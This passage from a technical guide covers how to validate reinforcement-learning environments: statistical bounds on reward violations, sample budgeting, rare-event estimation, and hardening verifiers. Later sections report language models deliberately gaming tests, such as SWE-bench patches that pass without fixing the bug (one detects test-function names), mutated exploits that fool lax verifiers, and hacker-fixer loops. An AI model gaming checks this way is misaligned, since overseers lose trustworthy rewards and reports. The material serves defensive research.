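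Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, while auditing all of them took about 293. The full correction improved the model sooner than the simple push did, but it had no advantage by the end. After five of the 20 rounds, the model answered 85.0% of a separate set of prompts correctly with the full correction and 65.6% with the simple push.

A bound check with limits of 0 and 1 would have passed both the model that was right 2.2% of the time and the one that was right 97.2% of the time.

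The experiment supports using audits, but its conditions were favourable. The researchers had taught the model both the exploit and the correct method, and a program supplied perfect audit labels. An agent that discovers an unfamiliar exploit may make errors that auditors do not recognise, and the theorem does not cover audits that consistently mislabel some responses.

Audits also make the earlier formulas more useful. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen accepted rollouts from a frozen agent and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its accepted rollouts are wrong. If audits catch only half of all errors, the limit doubles to about 2%.

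### Proving or enforcing the bound

Designers who know how an environment calculates its reward can sometimes work out the largest possible return without sampling. In the form example, each submission earns at most 1, so the return cannot exceed the number of submissions that the site rewards. If the code doesn't cap that number, the declared limit of 1 has no basis, and the designers have found the bug.

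Interval analysis automates such reasoning. pyRDDLGym, a toolkit that builds environments from models written in the planning language RDDL, replaces each quantity with its lowest and highest possible values and carries these through the model step by step. Its documentation gives the example of a ten-step task in which an agent controls how much water reservoirs release. For a policy that always releases 10% of the water, the analysis bounds the return between −6,000 and 18,861. For a policy that may release anything from 0 to 80 units, the bounds are −6,000 and 24,000.

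Such ranges are often too wide to be informative. Some random quantities, such as those with a normal distribution, have no largest or smallest value, so the analysis has to allow for infinitely large values. Simple interval arithmetic also doesn't account for how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

The toolkit can instead use the 5th and 95th percentiles of each random quantity, which narrows the first policy's range to between −1,529 and 8,799. This range is no longer a worst case, and it is not a 90% interval for the return either. Ten independent quantities all stay within their middle 90% only about 35% of the time. When one of them falls outside, the return may still be within the narrower range, but the calculation no longer guarantees it.

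A proof also depends on an accurate model. Wan and colleagues found formal methods that cover every possible run of a robot, but the methods' guarantees hold only if the criteria, the estimates of the robot's situation and the assumptions about its physics fit the task. There may be no complete model of a website that calls outside services.

Clipping enforces a bound without a model. A line of code replaces any return above 1 with 1 and any return below 0 with 0. It has to clip the total, because clipping each reward separately would still let the agent collect the form's reward twice. Designers should also record the original return, since clipping would otherwise hide the bug from the validator. If many legitimate returns are above the limit, clipping makes them all equal, and the agent can no longer learn which was better.

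Designers can combine sampling with a proved or enforced range, which makes Hoeffding's inequality valid. If they clip returns to between 0 and 1, the margin of 0.071 for 300 rollouts holds, but only for the average clipped return.

Neither proving the bound nor clipping the reward makes the reward correct. An agent can earn 1, which is within bounds, for copying the misleading hint. Similarly, GS and colleagues found that one policy for the walking robot completed its task in 98.5% of rollouts but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%. They therefore count a rollout as a failure if the robot either fails the task or exceeds the budget, which requires them to define beforehand what counts as unsafe.

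### Evidence about a trained agent

The most direct evidence about a trained agent comes from testing it on a newly drawn sample of conditions. The result applies to the frozen version of the agent in conditions like those sampled. If the developers train it further, the old bound applies to the new agent only if an additional argument connects the two.

One such argument starts from an event that must happen before a violation can occur. The form pays twice only when the confirmation page loads slowly. If the page is slow in 2 of 300 rollouts, the upper limit on slow pages is 2.08%, and no agent can trigger the double payment more often than that, however skilfully it exploits the bug. The limit applies to every future agent as long as the site stays the same and no agent can slow the page down or load it more often. The designers have to examine the site to establish those conditions.

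Similarity between two agents is weaker evidence. M is the largest ratio between their probabilities over all possible rollouts, so comparing their action probabilities on a sample of recorded rollouts cannot give an upper bound on it. Software could enforce a cap on the ratio at every step. A cap of 1.001 keeps M to about 1.1 over 100 steps, so a limit of 1% rises only to 1.1%, but it also means the new agent hardly differs from its predecessor.

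Designers can also treat whole training runs as the sample. Suppose they train 20 agents independently by the same method, and fresh checks find no serious problem in any of them. The zero-violation formula then gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the chance that the next run produces an agent with a problem those checks would catch. That limit is much weaker than 1% because 20 training runs count as only 20 observations, however many rollouts each agent completed. If the training method changes, designers have to start the count again.

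## How many samples to draw and how to divide them

Designers who want a stricter limit than 20 training runs or 300 rollouts can give have to decide how many more samples to draw, and whether to add policies, conditions or repeats. The number depends on the violation rate they need to exclude, how often they can tolerate failing an acceptable environment, and the resources each rollout requires.

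Solving the zero-violation formula for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) at 95% confidence. The table assumes that the rollouts are independent and that none of them is a violation.

| Rate to exclude | Rollouts for 95% confidence | Rollouts for 99% confidence | Machine time for 95%, at one minute per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 21 days |

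A limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many samples, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about 50%. The right row depends on how the environment will be used. Over a million training rollouts, a violation rate of 0.01% still means about 100 wrong returns.

Reducing false alarms requires more rollouts. Suppose crashes of the test server put 1 return in 1,000 out of range, and the designers consider that harmless. A check of 299 rollouts that allows no violations would fail this environment 26% of the time. If the designers allow one violation, they need 473 rollouts to exclude a violation rate of 1%, and the false alarm rate falls to 8%. If they allow two, they need 628 rollouts, and the false alarm rate falls to 3%.

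### Why 300 rollouts may be worth 19

The web-form check draws its 300 rollouts from ten policies. If the designers care only about those ten, the 1% limit on the policies' average violation rate still holds. Usually, though, the ten represent a wider population, such as all the agents that training might produce, and rollouts of the same policy then give partly redundant information about that population. A policy that never submits a form twice will produce 30 clean rollouts, and the last 29 add little to the information from the first.

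Let ρ be the correlation between two rollouts of the same policy, which is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between policies. Then m rollouts from each of k policies are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10 policies, 30 rollouts each and ρ = 0.5, that is 300/15.5, or about 19. The zero-violation limit rises from 1% to about 14%. The same 300 rollouts are worth far more when the designers spread them over more policies:

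| Policies × rollouts each | Worth, at ρ = 0.5 | Zero-violation limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 30 | 19 | 14% |
| 30 × 10 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 100 × 3 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

Extra rollouts of the same ten policies barely help, because the full set, however large, never gives more information than k/ρ = 20 independent rollouts.

These limits are approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, while the chance of a clean sample also depends on how violation rates are spread among policies. If some policies have violations in about 57% of their rollouts and the rest never do, the correct limit for the 10 × 30 check is about 15%. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a smoother spread with the same ρ, the correct limit is about 7%.

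A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for tests of language-model agents, at least when the groups are questions instead of policies. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, the correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions. It answered these correctly only 6.6% of the time, and most of the variation in its results was random.

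### Another policy, another condition or another repeat

If σ_b² is the variance between questions, σ_w² the variance between repeated runs of one question, n the number of questions and T the number of runs of each, the average score has a variance of

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

When the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term is constant, so Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many questions as possible. When σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

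That advice assumes a new question costs no more than another run of an old one. A new policy may cost much more, because somebody has to train it. Let C_p be the cost of obtaining a policy and C_r the cost of a rollout. Then k policies with m rollouts each cost k(C_p + mC_r), and the variance of the average is (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/k, where the groups are now policies. Multiplying cost by variance cancels k, and the product is smallest when

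m = √((C_p / C_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the best number of rollouts per policy, m, is the square root of the cost ratio. If a new policy costs as much as 900 rollouts, the designers should run each policy 30 times. If it is a short script that costs as much as 9 rollouts, they should run each policy only 3 times. They could then test 32 policies for slightly less than the cost of the original check, and the 96 rollouts would be worth 48 independent ones, compared with 19 for the original check.

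The same reasoning decides how often to repeat a condition, such as one particular form with one particular delay. If each policy gets its own conditions, the best number of repeats per condition is

r = √((C_c / C_r) × (σ_r² / σ_c²)),

where C_c is the extra cost of preparing a condition, σ_c² the variance between conditions and σ_r² the variance between repeats. When a program generates forms for almost nothing, r comes out below 1, so the designers should run each form once and generate another. When somebody writes each condition by hand at the cost of 10 rollouts, and repeats vary as much as conditions do, about 3 repeats are worth buying. A new policy is the best purchase when policies differ a lot or cost little. Repeats make sense mainly when new conditions are expensive or have run out.

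### Many checks at once

A validator rarely makes only one comparison. If it tests 20 average returns against their limits, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur in 64% of validations. (An out-of-range return is a violation however many checks the validator runs, so this concerns statistical tests, not the rule that one bad return fails the environment.)

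The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, as with agents chosen from a list. With 20 tests, each may raise a false alarm 0.25% of the time, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. To be 95% confident that all 20 environments have violation rates below 1%, designers need 597 clean rollouts from each, instead of the 299 needed for a single environment.

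The number of trials needed grows quickly when designers rank policies, because 10 policies make 45 pairs to compare. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by giving each pair a share of the error budget and, once a pair is decided, passing its share on, so that harder pairs receive the shares of easier ones. On data from robot benchmarks, the method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with similar guarantees. Researchers must set the rules for passing on shares before they collect any data.

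A less strict standard limits the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms raised. Budanaz and colleagues applied it at 5% to 48 comparisons of set-ups for programming agents, and found significant changes in speed in 6 and in token cost in 9. This standard suits a team choosing which alarms to investigate. If a single alarm blocks a release, Bonferroni or a method like AnyRank is more suitable.

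### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a team plans 299 rollouts with no violations allowed, but one occurs. The team continues to 473 rollouts, because a plan of that size would have allowed one violation. If a second occurs, it continues to 628, where the plan would have allowed two. Each plan, fixed in advance, passes an environment with a 1% violation rate just under 5% of the time. A team that stops at the first passing result passes that environment 9.3% of the time, and more stopping points would raise that further.

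Some standard advice can lead to this mistake. For comparing two learning algorithms, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with at least 15 runs of each and adding more if the confidence intervals are wide or overlap. More runs narrow the intervals, but a team that keeps adding them until the overlap disappears is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one.

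Designers can plan the three looks and divide the 5% between them, which moves the first look from 299 rollouts to 408. A sequential test allows a look after every rollout. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1 and compares a violation rate of 0.1% with one of 1%:

- after a clean rollout, multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009;
- after a violation, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1;
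- pass the environment when the score reaches 20.

If the true rate is 1% or higher, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An environment with no violations passes after 332 rollouts, 33 more than in the fixed plan. One violation delays the pass to rollout 587, but the team can keep sampling without breaking the guarantee. Stopping early on a failure is simpler, since a check that allows no violations can end at the first one.

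The savings can be substantial when the fixed plan is larger than necessary. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a sequential test for comparing two robot policies on success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such comparisons to partial credit and reports savings of 25–35%, or roughly 500–700 simulated runs. The savings are largest when the policies clearly differ, since comparing two nearly equal policies may still take the whole budget.

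### Violations too rare for random sampling

Three weeks of machine time may be acceptable for excluding a violation rate of 0.01%, but excluding a rate of one in a hundred million at the same speed would take about 570 years. Designers can instead search for violations deliberately, though a search doesn't measure the same thing as a random sample.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated car that could hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that could fall over. The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a network to learn from its falls which starting positions were dangerous. Weaker versions had fallen much more often during training, so the researchers trained the network on those falls instead. They then ran the final agent from the starting positions with the highest predicted risk.

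| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The table also gives the number of episodes needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

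Treating the search results for the car as a failure rate would give about 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 1,000. To recover the rate, the evaluator has to weight each result by the ratio of its probability in ordinary use to its probability in the search, a method called importance sampling.

In the form example, suppose the confirmation page is slow in 1 of 300 rollouts, and the agent submits twice on 30% of slow pages. The true violation rate is then 0.1%. A validator that makes the page slow in half of its 300 rollouts will see about 45 double payments, an apparent rate of 15%. Slow pages are 150 times as common in the test as in use, so the validator weights each double payment by 1/150, which gives an estimate of 15% × 1/150 = 0.1%. An ordinary sample would need about 53,000 rollouts to estimate the rate as precisely.

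The calculation works so well because all the violations come from slow pages and get the same weight. If the agent could also cause a double payment by a route that the test makes rarer, most samples would miss that route and give an estimate that is too low, while the few cases that did appear would carry large weights. For Uesato and colleagues, guided testing reduced the testing needed by less when they estimated a failure rate than when they searched for a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

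Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, similarly split the error of an importance-sampling estimate into a part from seeing too few events and a part from uneven weights. They altered a language model's parameters to make a chosen output more common, sampled from the altered model and weighted the results to correct for the change. For events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, in the settings where they could best check the answer, this was over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computing time for the alteration. The estimates were still rough, and with 128 samples on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16. The researchers also warn that having similar weights across the observed events does not show that no events were missed.

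*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations. Its estimates of flattery and invented facts were at least as accurate as those from random sampling at every sample size. Larger changes produce more of the unwanted outputs but move the model further from the one under test, so the designers have to balance the two.

Splitting divides a rare event into stages without changing the agent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) expresses the event's probability as the product of the chances of passing each stage given the one before. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could have four stages, each with a chance of 1 in 10. The evaluator runs many rollouts to the first stage, copies those that pass, and continues from the copies. In the form example, the stages might be reaching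 the confirmation page, finding it slow, and pressing the button again. The evaluator must be able to save and restore the environment's state, as Go-Explore does with Atari games.

A splitting method also needs a good measure of progress. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested one on stories that turn toxic about once in 80,000 attempts. At intervals they sorted the unfinished stories into groups, copied stories in sparse groups and dropped some from crowded ones, and adjusted the weights so that each group kept its total. Such estimates are correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but their efficiency varied greatly:

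- grouping by the model's internal state early on and by a toxicity score later was up to 2.16 times as efficient as random sampling;
- grouping by the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient;
- grouping at random was 0.18 times as efficient, and 91% of the runs gave an estimate of zero.

"Correct on average" is little comfort to a designer who runs the method once and gets zero.

Splitting remains more accurate if the designers later tighten the declared limit. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic and reused old samples, two methods based on altered sampling had errors of about 60%, while their own had errors of 1–14%. These newer experiments used text written from a fixed prompt, so the savings may differ for an agent that works on a website.

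Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided sampling side by side, and using the random estimate if random sampling finds several failures. This takes at most twice as much work as random sampling alone, which is worth it to protect against a bad guide.

### How far identical runs can differ

Sample sizes also have to allow for variation between identical runs. In HPCAgent-Bench (October 2026), Budanaz and colleagues ran each combination of program, model and randomness setting 20 times. They measured the spread as the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup, which treats doubling and halving as changes of equal size.

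At the usual randomness setting, the spread between runs ranged from almost 0 to 1.73. The largest spread came from Qwen3.8-27B on a text-searching program, because the agent chose different methods in different runs. Five runs used the textbook algorithm and had a median speedup of 0.90, which is slower than the original program. Four runs used a lookup table spread over several processors and had a median speedup of 79. At the other extreme, OSS-120B had a speedup of 0.99 in all 20 runs on another program, so its results were consistent but it never made the program faster. Setting the randomness to zero often reduced the spread, but on the text-searching program it roughly doubled OSS-120B's spread, from 0.67 to 1.38.

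The researchers then calculated the smallest effect that a comparison of two set-ups would detect 80% of the time, with one run per program in each:

smallest ratio = exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √n),

where σ is the typical spread and n the number of programs. With 40 programs, it is 1.3 for OSS-120B (σ = 0.41) and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B (σ = 1.09). A change that made Qwen's programs 50% faster would therefore usually go unnoticed. For token cost, the smallest detectable ratio is about 1.4. By the same formula, detecting a 10% gain in speed would take about 290 programs for OSS-120B and 2,050 for Qwen.

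Even these figures may be optimistic. They rest on only four programs, and the formula leaves out the possibility that a change helps some programs more than others. Repeating the same 40 programs would reduce the effect of luck in individual runs, but not the variation in how much the change helps each program.

### Settling a dispute about the budget

Suppose one designer thinks 300 rollouts of ten policies are plenty and another wants 100 policies. They disagree about ρ, which a pilot can measure. They could run ten policies five times each and calculate two quantities: the average variance among rollouts of the same policy (W), and five times the variance of the ten policy averages (B). Then

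σ_b² = (B − W)/5 and ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + W).

If B is 0.30 and W is 0.05, σ_b² is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5. Subtracting W matters in a small pilot because chance alone makes the averages differ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies this correction to every combination of task and set-up with at least three runs. It also subtracts each task's average before pooling tasks, since differences in difficulty would otherwise be mistaken for differences between set-ups.

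The designers can also use the pilot to decide how to divide the budget among conditions and repeats, but only if it includes several conditions per policy and at least two runs of some of those conditions. The pilot will probably contain no violations, so they have to measure a related, more common behaviour, such as how often each policy presses the button twice when the validator makes the page load slowly. The correlation for that behaviour may differ from the one for violations in ordinary use.

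Ten policies give only a rough estimate of ρ. If the returns are roughly normal, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 0.22 to 0.80, so the 300 rollouts are equivalent to between 12 and 40 independent ones. Even at 40, the zero-violation limit is about 7%, so the designer who wants more policies is right.

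## Which policies to test with

Adding policies helps only if they behave differently. If all 100 policies fill in the web form and submit it once, the validator never detects a double payment, however it divides its rollouts among them. Designers need to know what each kind of policy can reveal and how to tell whether two policies differ.

### From doing nothing to searching for exploits

The simplest policy to test with is one that does nothing. It should normally earn nothing, so any reward it gets needs an explanation. For example, if the website fills in the user's country by default, a do-nothing agent might earn 0.2 for a field it never touched.

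Published benchmarks have this problem too. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, judges an agent mainly by the final state of a database. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the database as it was. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that quits immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail ones. Shao and colleagues describe a test program that gave an empty submission a perfect score, even though the program's own validity check had rejected the submission. For programming tasks, the equivalent check is to run the tests on the unrepaired program, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *TestJack*, a method for auditing coding benchmarks. A test that already passes on that program provides no evidence that a repair works.

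A random policy is useful for checking the average reward. Suppose each of the form's five fields is a menu with ten options. Random choices get a tenth of the fields right, so the average return should be about 0.1, and a much higher average means the verifier rewards wrong values. But a random policy completes the whole form correctly only once in 100,000 attempts, so it is almost never useful for checking what happens after a perfect submission.

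A scripted correct solution tests for the opposite mistake, a verifier that rejects good work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, the reference solution scores 1.000 on every task and a do-nothing agent scores 0.000, as designers want. But a reference solution takes only one route through the environment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found tools with bugs, including one that reports success without saving anything. Running the reference solutions could not show whether any other route led to the bugs, so the researchers built other routes by hand to reach them.

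Designers can script a wrong solution by changing one detail of a correct one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) did this with τ-bench. A correct run scored 1.0, and copies with one wrong database entry or a wrong answer scored 0.0. Typing nonsense into all five fields of the form would serve the same purpose.

Rajan automated the method for 40 scientific tasks by scaling, shuffling or deleting parts of the reference outputs. Of the 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optima were undefined. Language models had attacked the same tasks without exploiting any of these five graders. An attacker looks for shortcuts and can easily miss a tolerance that is too loose.

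Checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved during training, show what behaviour the reward reinforces. If returns rise from one checkpoint to the next while audited correctness falls, the agent has found an exploit. Early checkpoints are also useful because weaker agents may fail more often, as Uesato's simulated humanoid did. But checkpoints exist only once training has begun, and they reveal only behaviour that arose in that training run. To find exploits earlier, designers can mutate known ones or ask a strong language model to search for new ones.

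### Counting behaviours instead of policies

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out that reinforcement learning has no agreed definition of diversity. Counting trained networks is not enough to measure it, because networks with different parameters may behave identically (*System Neural Diversity*, 2023). For a validator, two policies differ if they reach different situations or act differently in the same one.

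To measure this, designers first describe each policy's behaviour as a list of numbers, φ. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) suggests the final state, the sequence of actions or the total reward. The total reward is a poor choice here, because an agent that earns 1 for typing nonsense would look identical to an honest one. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) describes a method that records each policy's actions in N sampled states and calculates the similarity of policies i and j as

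K(i, j) = exp(−‖φ(i) − φ(j)‖² / (2l²N)),

where l sets how large a difference counts. The similarity is 1 for identical behaviour and close to 0 for very different behaviour.

The average distance between policies is a misleading measure of their diversity. Ten policies that form two groups of identical copies show only two behaviours, but their average distance is large if the groups are far apart. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore uses the determinant of the similarity matrix, which is 0 whenever two policies are identical. That suits training a population, where duplicates are a failure, but it is too strict for a validator, because one duplicate among ten policies wastes some rollouts but the other nine are still useful.

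A more suitable measure for k policies is

effective number = k² / (sum of all K(i, j)²).

If the similarity between the two groups is 0, the sum is 50 and the effective number is 100/50 = 2. Ten completely different policies have an effective number of 10. If two of the ten are identical and every other pair is completely different, the effective number is 100/12, or about 8.3.

The result depends on which states the designers sample. If no sampled state includes a slow confirmation page, an agent that submits twice on slow pages looks the same as one that never does. *AutoQD* (2025) compares the states that policies visit and the actions they take in their own rollouts, but a small sample of rollouts could miss the slow page too. Designers should deliberately include rare situations that might affect the reward.

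### Mutating known exploits

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, published in June 2026, Jaideep Ray measured how effective mutated exploits are. For each of three kinds of task, he wrote a lax verifier with planted bugs and a strict verifier. The lax arithmetic verifier takes the first number in a response as the answer, while the strict one requires a marked final answer. For tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, the lax verifier checks only that the required fields exist. For code, the lax verifier runs only the visible tests and also accepts a program that prints the expected answer.

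A generator produced answers with known mistakes, along with some correct arithmetic answers, and both verifiers judged each one. Ray calls an answer an exploit candidate if the lax verifier accepts it and the strict one rejects it. He ran the main test with seeds 0 to 9 and averaged the results.

| Task | Answers per seed (wrong) | Wrong answers accepted, lax | Wrong answers accepted, strict | Exploit candidates, reworded answers | Exploit candidates after one adaptive round |
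|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 200 (120) | 83.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 100% |
| Tool calls | 500 (500) | 86.9% | 0% | 88.8% | 100% |
| Code | 100 (100) | 55.7% | 0% | 53.3% | 100% |

The last two columns come from a further test, in which the generator first changed the surface form of the answers. In the adaptive round, it kept only the exploit candidates and mutated them again, and every new answer was also an exploit candidate. This 100% is a share of all answers, and the generator had already discarded the failures, so it is not a false-positive rate. It does show that small changes to an exploit leave it working, so a verifier that blocks only the exact text of a known exploit can still be fooled by variants of it.

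Ray also counted how many tries a search needed to find an exploit. The search drew answers from a fixed pool of templates and saw only the reward. It found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four tries in all of them. It found none with the strict verifiers. These results did not require a clever search, since two independent random draws would succeed just as often in arithmetic if about 76% of the templates were exploits.

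A simple learner that chose among arithmetic templates reached an average reward of 0.972 from the lax verifier, but the strict one accepted only 16.9% of its answers. When it was trained on the strict verifier instead, it got 90.6% right. Because Ray planted the bugs and chose the pool of templates in advance, these figures do not estimate how often a language model would find exploits in training.

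The paired test is still useful for choosing repairs. In one series, requiring a marked final answer cut the lax arithmetic verifier's false positives from 83.3% to 23.3%. Adding a check for contradictory answers changed nothing, and a tighter numerical tolerance then removed the remaining false positives. Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source answer checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was a mistake depends on the format the designers require.

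### Asking a strong model to attack

A language model can look for exploits that nobody has put into a template. In the November 2026 version of his audit, Rajan used one to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all bugs in the Python libraries Astropy and Django. The model received the bug description, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

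A patch that passes may be a correct repair, even if the attacker meant it to be wrong. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the reference fix in two stages:

1. A program compared the changed lines, ignoring spacing, comments and one trivial difference in wording. A match meant that the attacker had submitted the reference fix.
2. For the remaining patches, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6–12 inputs. The script ran twice on the reference fix, to discard inputs with unstable results, and once on each patch. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result on any remaining input.

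The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests on 14 tasks. On three of them it had submitted the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Without the comparison to the reference fix, the rate would have been 28.6%. One real exploit was an Astropy patch that looked for the names of two test functions and changed its behaviour only when one of them was running.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks in each run | Average | Average, counting only inputs the fault description mentions |
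|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 11 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28, 29, 28 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 14, 18, 15 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacking model and what it can see, as well as on the tests. Without the excerpt from the reference fix, Sonnet 5.5 had no indication of which repair to avoid, and 31% of its passing patches were the reference fix. An agent in training would not normally see the excerpt either, so the 32.0% rate without it is closer to that agent's situation than the 57.8% rate with it.

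The last column is the safer estimate of how many tasks accept wrong patches. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix on an input that the fault description doesn't mention may be a legitimate alternative. A difference on an input from the description is stronger evidence that the patch is wrong, but it isn't proof, because the description and the reference fix sometimes disagree.

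The three Sonnet 5.5 runs together found 35 hackable tasks, or 71% of the 49. All three runs found 21 of these, two found another 8, and only one found the remaining 6. On average, each run found two tasks that the other two missed, and a fourth would probably add about two more. But when repeated runs find few new tasks, this shows only that this attacker has found most of what it can find. Three runs of Sonnet 4 might also have reached the point of finding few new tasks, with a total well below Sonnet 5.5's.

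### Wrong patches in training data

The attacks show which wrong patches the tests would accept, but not whether anyone has trained a model on such patches. Rajan checked this with the recorded runs used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, including the one whose patch recognised the test's random generator. He compared 873 patches, one per task from 12 software projects, with the reference fixes. All had passed their tests, but 169 (19.4%) gave a different result than the reference fix on an input from the fault description. A language model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 wrong, or 6.9% of all the patches compared. Many of the others differed harmlessly, for example in formatting.

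A second model confirmed 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either reviewer's judgement is enough. No person labelled these patches. The first reviewer judged 5.4% of the patches in the training data of another project, R2E-Gym, to be wrong.

An audit like this can also produce tests that repair hackable tasks. In a larger pass over the SWE-agent-LM-32B data, Rajan identified 324 wrong patches and, for 290 of them, obtained tests that pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch. Running the tests was essential, because in an earlier experiment 61.9% of model-written repair tests failed on the reference fix and would have rejected correct work. A model used as a judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one.

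### Do repaired verifiers withstand new attacks?

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the cycle of attack and repair. One language model, the hacker, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the verifier to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers share repairs between tasks that use the same test software.

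The researchers built the repairs with Gemini 3 Flash and tested them with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro either attacked without help or tried to carry out other people's published exploits, which had not appeared in the loop. KernelBench tasks involve writing faster programs for graphics processors, and Terminal Bench tasks involve working at a computer's command line.

| | Published exploits, before → after | Attacks without help, before → after | Honest attempts accepted, before → after |
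|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| Terminal Bench | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench repairs did withstand new attacks, but under favourable conditions. All the tasks share one verifier, which Zhong and colleagues tested on a single task. The solver in that test was a fixed reference solution that never used the standard method for loading custom code, so the fixer got no warning when a repair blocked that method. The loop's final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt, and the researchers had to relax two of its defences to get the 98% in the table. An attack success rate is therefore meaningless without the acceptance rate for honest work, and one scripted solution is not enough to measure that rate.

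On Terminal Bench, where the tasks differ more, most of the published exploits that had worked before still worked. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved on this in October in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They moved the verifier into a separate environment that receives only the agent's output files. They replayed a collection of honest solutions after every repair and had a solver attempt the task afresh. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model, made the repairs, and Claude Opus 5 attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

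| Verifier | Attack without help | Attack with published exploits | Attack after reading the verifier's code | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated from the agent | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The final verifier is much better at resisting attackers that cannot see its code than attackers that can. Which figure is relevant, 12.1% or 63.1%, depends on how much an agent can learn about the verifier during training. The agent may not read the code, but it receives a reward for every attempt, which gives it far more feedback than an attacker with only three attempts per task.

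### A fixed catalogue or a changing attacker

With a fixed catalogue of attacks, designers can compare this year's environment with last year's. If they save the attacker's actions and patches, they can replay them even after a company withdraws the model that produced them. If a stored attack no longer runs, they should record an error, because a failure with a trivial cause, such as a moved file, is not evidence about the verifier.

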